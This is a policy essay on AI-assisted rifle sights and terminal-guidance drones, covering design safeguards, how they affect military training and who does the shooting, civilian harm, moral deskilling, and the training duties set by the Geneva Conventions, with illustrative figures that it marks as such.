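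The earlier example of the held shot suggests how much this could help. With a mean wait of 1.9 seconds before the shot, a soldier who needed a full second to let go would be too late about 41% of the time. If software recognised every surrender within 0.2 seconds, the rifle would fire first about 10% of the time. If it recognised only 60% of surrenders and the soldier had to catch the rest, the rifle would fire first about 22% of the time. The 22% figure assumes that the soldier keeps watching as carefully as before, which can't be taken for granted.

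Few designs of this kind seem to be in service.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate controls for lock-on and firing | In service on SMASH sights |
| Lock against shots at the head, with a bypass | On sale from FN Herstal |
| Leg-only mode | Patented, with no confirmed product |
| Display of the software's confidence | Part of Athena AI, but not known on a rifle sight |
| Counter-drone sight that can't lock on to people | Feasible in software, with no known order |
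| Time limit on the held shot | No known product |
| Held shot that cancels when the target surrenders | No known product |
| Gun that won't fire at plainly unlawful targets | Proposal |

A separate lock-on switch, like the one Janes describes on SMASH, makes the soldier choose a target before committing to shoot it. An army would lose this safeguard if it adopted a mode that locks on to the next person automatically.

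After a long wait, a time limit would make the soldier release the trigger, look again and decide whether to pull it again. With the same mean wait of 1.9 seconds, a 5-second limit would interrupt about 7% of shots and a 3-second limit about 21%. Limits this short would be a nuisance against drones, which can take much longer to hit, so the sight would need a different limit for each kind of target.

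Showing uncertainty is harder on a rifle than at a desk because a soldier has no time to interpret a percentage. Athena AI displays its confidence levels, and Roberson and colleagues want operators to learn when to trust them and when to cross-check. On a rifle, a faint or broken box, like the dimming symbols in the Canadian experiments, would be quicker to read than a percentage.

The simplest restriction would be to issue counter-drone sights that can't track people, but armies don't seem to be asking for this. The Dutch military bought an anti-drone model mainly for use against drones (Lappin 2022), yet Smart Shooter's *SMASH AD* (2022) lists a range of up to 300 metres for ground targets and 250 metres for drones. Savage's *British Army to receive new C-UAS capability* reports that British sights have a "drone mode", but a mode that a soldier can switch off is a weaker restriction than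 software that can't track people.

Removing the person-tracking function should be technically possible. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, said in sponsored content in Haaretz (2023) that the company can add new kinds of target through software updates, and had extended the system to maritime operations that way. A soldier whose sight tracked only drones could still use the plain aiming dot to shoot at an attacker, so the restriction wouldn't prevent self-defence. But an update could also quickly restore person-tracking, so an army that relied on the restriction would have to control who can install updates.

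## Do these systems encourage armies to deploy less-trained shooters?

AI-assisted sights probably make armies more willing to give shooting jobs to people with less training. Medics, drivers and guards already train to use the sights against drones. But there seems to be no public case of an army cutting marksmanship training because it bought such sights. The best evidence that software can replace a fighter's skill comes from Ukrainian attack drones rather than rifles.

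Teaching somebody to shoot well takes time, ammunition and instructors, and armies do it because trained soldiers hit more often. If a sight provides most of the accuracy, training adds less, and an army can use people it would once have thought unsuited to the job.

The earlier gated-rifle example gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In that example, the unsupported shooter's aim wandered by 0.30 metres. Suppose training halves this to 0.15 metres.

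| | Untrained shooter | Trained shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit with an ordinary sight | 12% | 39% |
| Chance of a hit with a 0.10-metre gate | 84% | 84% |
| Mean wait for the gated shot | 1.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Training more than triples the chance of a hit with an ordinary sight but adds almost nothing to accuracy with the gate. With the gate, though, a trained shooter fires in just over a quarter of the time an untrained one takes, which matters a lot when a drone is diving at a trench. The shorter wait also leaves less time for a fighter to surrender or a child to step into view. An army with these sights would therefore still benefit from marksmanship training, although mostly for speed.

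### What the makers promise

Smart Shooter (2025) advertises SMASH to police forces as a way to reduce training hours and ammunition, and says that it "brings all shooters to an expert level". It makes a more modest claim to armies, that SMASH helps "ordinary soldiers" aim accurately when they are tired or under stress.

TrackingPoint made a similar offer to hunters. According to Scientific American, its customers wanted to go on an African safari or an Alaskan bear hunt but had no time to learn long-range shooting. They paid $22,500 to $27,500 for a rifle, roughly twice the price of an exceptional conventional one. *The Smart Rifle That Decides When to Shoot (and Never Misses)*, published by the defence conference company IDGA, contrasted the years it takes to train a military sniper with the "matter of minutes" a buyer would need. Alton (2020) went further in *New Computer Technology Makes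 Anyone a Good Marksman with Little Training*, writing that such rifles "promise to make marksmanship irrelevant".

These comparisons cover only the shot. When Kerr hit the target at 750 yards, a guide had set up the rifle on a table, propped the barrel on a bipod and explained when to press each button. The target was white steel with a red bull's-eye, so she couldn't have mistaken it for anything else. Military snipers also learn to hide, move unseen, watch a place for hours and report what they find, and a computer that times the shot doesn't shorten that training.

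In Techtime's *US and The Netherlands exemine Automatic Sight* (2020), Smart Shooter vice-president Abraham Mazor said that Dutch soldiers had arrived at a trial of the SMASH sight "without prior experience" and were shooting down drones after several minutes of instruction. But these were combat soldiers from the air force, the navy and the special forces, so they were presumably new to the sight and not to rifles. The trial is decent evidence that a trained shooter can learn to use the sight quickly, but it doesn't show that the sight can make up for missing rifle training.

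Users disagree about how hard the sight is to learn. Lance Corporal Howes, the British army driver, told Forces News that it "just takes a few goes to get used to". At the US military's counter-drone school, where students practise in virtual reality before they go to the range, the instructor Paul Bliefernich told Lange that "it takes a lot of time and practice". Both could be right, since a soldier may understand the sight within an hour but need weeks to hit a swinging balloon reliably.

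### What a sight costs

Britain's first order was for 225 sights at £4.6 million, or about £20,400 each including support. DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement agency, placed it under a five-year agreement worth up to £20 million. There seems to be no published British figure for the cost of training a marksman, so the cost of a sight can't be compared directly with the cost of training.

If a day on the range costs £300 per soldier in pay, ammunition, transport and instructors (a made-up figure, to show the scale), one sight costs as much as 68 days of shooting. Spread over five years, that is nearly 14 days a year, probably more range time than most medics or drivers get. At this price, an army that bought everyone a sight to save on range days would lose money.

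Buying sights makes more financial sense if several soldiers share one, as guards on a tower could. Unlike training, a sight also stays with the unit when a soldier leaves. In a long war, time is often scarcer than money. An army that needs more shooters next month can buy sights, but it can't wait months for soldiers to be trained.

### Have armies changed who shoots, or how they train?

The first British sights were meant for soldiers who fight on foot and already train with rifles. DE&S said they would go to high-readiness units in "dismounted close combat", with more to follow across the army, navy and air force. But according to Forces News, the airborne brigade's course also trained medics, signallers and a driver as counter-drone specialists, who were due to return to their units and teach their colleagues.

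American users are similarly varied. Lange describes the sight as equipment for patrols and tower guards. One soldier who trained with it was a fire control specialist from a transportation terminal battalion, a unit that moves cargo.

So a fairly wide group of people has access to the sight, but this is weak evidence that armies want to save on training. Drones attack aid posts and fuel convoys as well as infantry platoons, and the people there need a way to defend themselves. These soldiers also received extra training to use the sight.

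The US Marine Corps has made its shooting test harder. *New tech aims to make Marines more lethal shooters* (South, 2024) describes a 2018 study of combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, which found that marines had only a 30% chance of a lethal hit if they or the target were moving, if there were several targets, or if they didn't know the distance. In 2021 the Corps responded with the first major overhaul of its annual rifle test in a century, adding moving targets, barricades and quick drills at 25 yards. It later ordered $11.3 million worth of shooting simulators and tried out devices that correct a marine's technique without live ammunition.

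The Corps made these changes before it ordered 84 SMASH sights in 2025, so they aren't evidence of how the sights affected training, but they show that a force with poor hit rates may decide to practise more. Simulators weaken the case for replacing practice by making it cheaper.

No army seems to have cut its training, perhaps simply because none has enough of these sights. A British airborne platoon has only one. The platoon's other soldiers still have to shoot without it, and so does the soldier who carries it when its battery runs out. An army that gave every soldier a sight would be much more tempted to cut training.

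### Ukrainian drones that steer themselves at the end

Ukraine is a better test of whether software lets more people operate weapons, because its forces are short of people and have used this kind of software in combat. Many of its attack drones are small aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They are hard to fly by hand because the video can lag by two or three seconds, the target may be moving, and jamming often cuts the link just as the drone gets close.

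CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, explains how final guidance works on drones. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target, confirms it and locks on. The drone's own computer then steers the last stretch, even if the link to the pilot fails. Lock-on serves much the same purpose on a rifle sight.

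| How the drone reaches the target | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| By hand, most missions | 10–15% |
| By hand, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| With final guidance | 70–80% |

If these figures hold for beginners, a beginner with the software does better than an expert without it. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, and concludes that more of them can now use the weapon. Critics of rifle sights worry about this mechanism, but drone users describe it as a benefit.

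The figures come from interviews with officers and with companies that profit from selling drones. Part of the improvement comes from overcoming jamming, which has little to do with a pilot's skill. The half-hour of training covers only the automatic functions. Ukrainian schools still teach manual flying, which pilots need to reach the target area.

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* gives similar numbers from a manufacturer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who said one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. Bondar told the newspaper she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in drones.

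One user quoted in National Security Journal would prefer three standard drones to one with onboard AI, because of the cost of the extra chips and cameras. Whether that is the better choice depends on the pilot's skill. If each standard drone has a 15% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of three will hit about 39% of the time, compared with 75% for a single AI-guided drone. A highly skilled pilot with a 40% chance per drone would succeed about 78% of the time with three. The software therefore helps units without skilled pilots most, as one would expect if it replaces skill.

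Ukraine has not moved steadily in this direction, however. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5% (Breaking Defense, 2025). Since then, drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have spread as another answer to jamming. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable keeps the pilot connected all the way to the target, so by itself it does not reduce the skill required.

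Final guidance doesn't help the pilot decide what to attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a person still has to identify the target. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

Better detection might even make the pilot's check harder. In a report for Radio Svoboda, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote an enthusiastic description of software that puts a box around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not even see it. Even a well-trained pilot can't check a target they can't see. And if the link fails after the lock-on, the pilot can't call off the attack, whereas a soldier with a gated rifle can usually stop the shot by releasing the trigger.

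### More hits, including on the wrong people

Weaker training does the most damage when a sight makes nearly every shot hit. Suppose a soldier fires one shot at a person in each of 1,000 engagements and has wrongly chosen a civilian in 5% of them. These numbers are illustrative. The hit rates of 12% and 84% come from the earlier example, and nobody has measured how often soldiers with such sights choose the wrong target.

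| | Ordinary sight, 5% wrong targets | Assisted sight, 5% wrong targets | Assisted sight, 10% wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 880 | 160 | 160 |
| Hits on fighters | 114 | 798 | 756 |
| Hits on wrongly chosen civilians | 6 | 42 | 84 |

As in the earlier comparison, better aim increases wrongful hits, here from 6 to 42. If the army also deploys shooters who misidentify targets twice as often, the number rises to 84.

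This overstates the harm in one respect. Each group whose targets are wrong 5% of the time hits one civilian for every 19 fighters, so an army that stopped after hitting 114 fighters would hit about 6 civilians with either sight. With the less-trained soldiers, it would hit about 13. The sight itself therefore leads to more wrongful hits if soldiers take just as many shots with it, but not if they use it to fight the same battle with fewer shots.

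Soldiers also rarely stop after one shot. The next table shows how many civilians wrongly chosen as targets are hit in the same 1,000 engagements, assuming the target stays in view.

| How long the soldier keeps firing | Ordinary sight, 5% wrong targets | Assisted sight, 5% wrong targets | Assisted sight, 10% wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | 6 | 42 | 84 |
| Up to three shots | 16 | 50 | 100 |
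| Until the target is hit | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the bottom row, better aim helps only bystanders. Soldiers would miss about 7,300 times with the ordinary sight before hitting everyone they aimed at, and about 190 times with the assisted sight. If one miss in 500 struck a bystander, the assisted sight would spare about 14 bystanders. Doubling the share of wrong targets would add 50 wrongful hits, far more than the sight would prevent.

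The doubling is an assumption and might be wrong. An army could cut the hours soldiers spend shooting at paper targets without affecting their judgment about whom to shoot, since paper targets don't exercise it. The risk is greater if the sight changes who does the shooting. Signallers and drivers usually have less practice than infantry both at shooting and at telling a frightened civilian from a fighter.

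### Does cheap accuracy make judgment more valuable?

Some economists would expect armies to invest more in their soldiers' judgment as machines improve. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier to obtain, which raises the value of what it must be combined with, chiefly good data and clear judgment. They conclude that the human element in war will become more important.

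Georgia Tech's summary of the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. On a SMASH rifle, the data are the camera's picture and the range. The computer predicts where the bullet and the target will meet, and the soldier judges whether to shoot the person. The soldier and the computer share the action.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay uses bread and butter to explain complements, which are goods that are each worth more when the other is plentiful. If a baker starts selling cheaper bread, people buy more butter and jam, and new shops open next to the bakery.

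The worked example supports this. Suppose identification training halves the share of wrong targets from 10% to 5%. In 1,000 single shots, this prevents 6 wrongful hits with the ordinary sight and 42 with the assisted sight. The same training therefore does seven times as much to protect civilians when soldiers have the assisted sight.

However, an army won't necessarily pay for judgment just because it is more valuable. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, that person and their family suffer most of the harm. The army suffers some too, through friendly fire, occasional scandals and angry villagers who stop sharing information, but probably not enough to make it spend what the training is worth. Accuracy is also easy to measure on a range, while good judgment is harder to measure because it often means not firing. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that good data and clear judgment may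 be missing in war.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly says that handing over technical work would leave people more time for legal judgment only "in a perfect world".

### Moral skills need practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that automation could cause moral deskilling in armed forces. On this view, people learn to make good moral decisions through practice, as they learn any other skill, and they lose that practice when a machine makes the decisions for them.

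Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* applies a similar argument to AI that helps choose targets. Ethical reasoning takes time and has to be learned, but digital systems reward speed and tend to present information as a prompt to act. Schwarz compares this to the red alert on a phone, which people come to expect and respond to. Schwarz quotes the military ethicist David Whetham, who uses "ethical muscle memory" to mean that people find it easier to do the right thing if they have already thought through a similar situation. Schwarz expects this memory to fade when technology shapes what soldiers know and how they act.

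The argument applies better to the target cue than to the gated trigger. A red box on a display is much like a red alert on a phone, and soldiers may learn to respond to it without thinking. The gated trigger doesn't choose the target, so a soldier who finds targets unaided gets as much practice at choosing them as before.

Neither philosopher's argument depends on measurements of soldiers' judgment before and after they use such systems, so the size of the effect is unknown. "Deskilling" is also a slightly misleading word for the problem with rifle sights. An infantry sergeant with years of practice in deciding whom not to shoot could lose some of that skill, but the more immediate danger is that the sight makes a signaller who never learned it look ready for a job that requires it.

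### The longbow and the musket

TrackingPoint's firearms specialist compared its rifles to the change from bows to guns, the standard historical example of a new weapon that needed less skill. English archers took years to build the strength and technique to draw a war bow, and in 1363 Edward III ordered able-bodied men to practise on feast days. A recruit could learn to use a musket in weeks. In the usual account, this helped European governments raise much larger armies.

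Ease of training was only part of the reason for the change from bows to muskets. Muskets were better against armour, and English officials were complaining about the decline of archery long before the army gave up the bow. Armies also kept training their soldiers, but replaced the individual skill of archery with a collective one suited to the musket. Jacob de Gheyn's Dutch drill book of 1607 broke the handling of a musket into more than forty positions, which soldiers rehearsed together until they could load and fire on command.

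The comparison therefore supports the claim that easier weapons widen recruitment, and it suggests that armies train people in the skills a new weapon requires when their own success depends on it. But it is weak evidence about what happens to soldiers' judgment, because a musketeer fired into a formation on an officer's order and didn't have to decide whether a particular man was a lawful target. A soldier with an AI-assisted rifle has to make that decision for every shot, and poor training in it mostly harms other people.

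### What the law requires armies to teach

Article 83 of Additional Protocol I requires states to include the Geneva Conventions and the protocol in military instruction, and to spread knowledge of them as widely as possible in peace and war. Article 87 requires commanders, according to their level of responsibility, to make sure that troops know their obligations under both. Customary law places a similar duty to teach the law on states outside the protocol (Rule 142 in Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*).

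The ICRC's *Handbook on International Rules Governing Military Operations* (2013) says this training matters more as modern weapons become more destructive. But the rules don't set a number of hours, require a test or mention shooting. An army could arguably comply by giving a lecture, and soldiers might then know that civilians are protected but still be unable to recognise one at dusk.

Medics need to be taught how using the sight can affect their legal protection, as well as how to lock on and fire. Under the First Geneva Convention, they keep their protected status if they use weapons to defend themselves or their patients, but they can lose it by committing acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical duties. A medic who shoots down a drone diving at an aid post is plausibly defending the patients, but one who shoots down a reconnaissance drone to help a nearby infantry company has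 a much weaker case for keeping that protection.

An army that did want to shorten its marksmanship course would have to look at everything soldiers learn there.

| What a soldier learns | Does the sight supply it? |
|---|---|
| Holding the rifle steady | Mostly, at the cost of a wait |
| Allowing for distance and a moving target | Yes |
| Shooting when the battery is dead | No |
| Checking what is behind the target | No |
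| Telling a weapon from a tool at a distance | No |
| Holding fire when unsure | No |

The army could reasonably cut some of the hours it spends on the top two rows. It should move those hours to the other rows and add practice with things an ordinary rifle doesn't have, such as false boxes and a shot the soldier has to abandon halfway. Someone from a desk job would need more of this practice than an infantry soldier, so the people who gain the most accuracy from the sight should probably get the longest course.

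Soldiers would also have to pass a test of judgment, and a short one wouldn't be enough. In a test with 20 figures, a soldier who misjudges one figure in ten has a 12% chance of a perfect score, and one who misjudges one in twenty has a 36% chance, so a perfect score does little to tell them apart. With 200 figures and a limit of 14 mistakes, the test would fail the first soldier and pass the second about nine times in ten each. That is too many figures for most live ranges, but a simulator like those the Marine Corps has ordered could show them in an afternoon.
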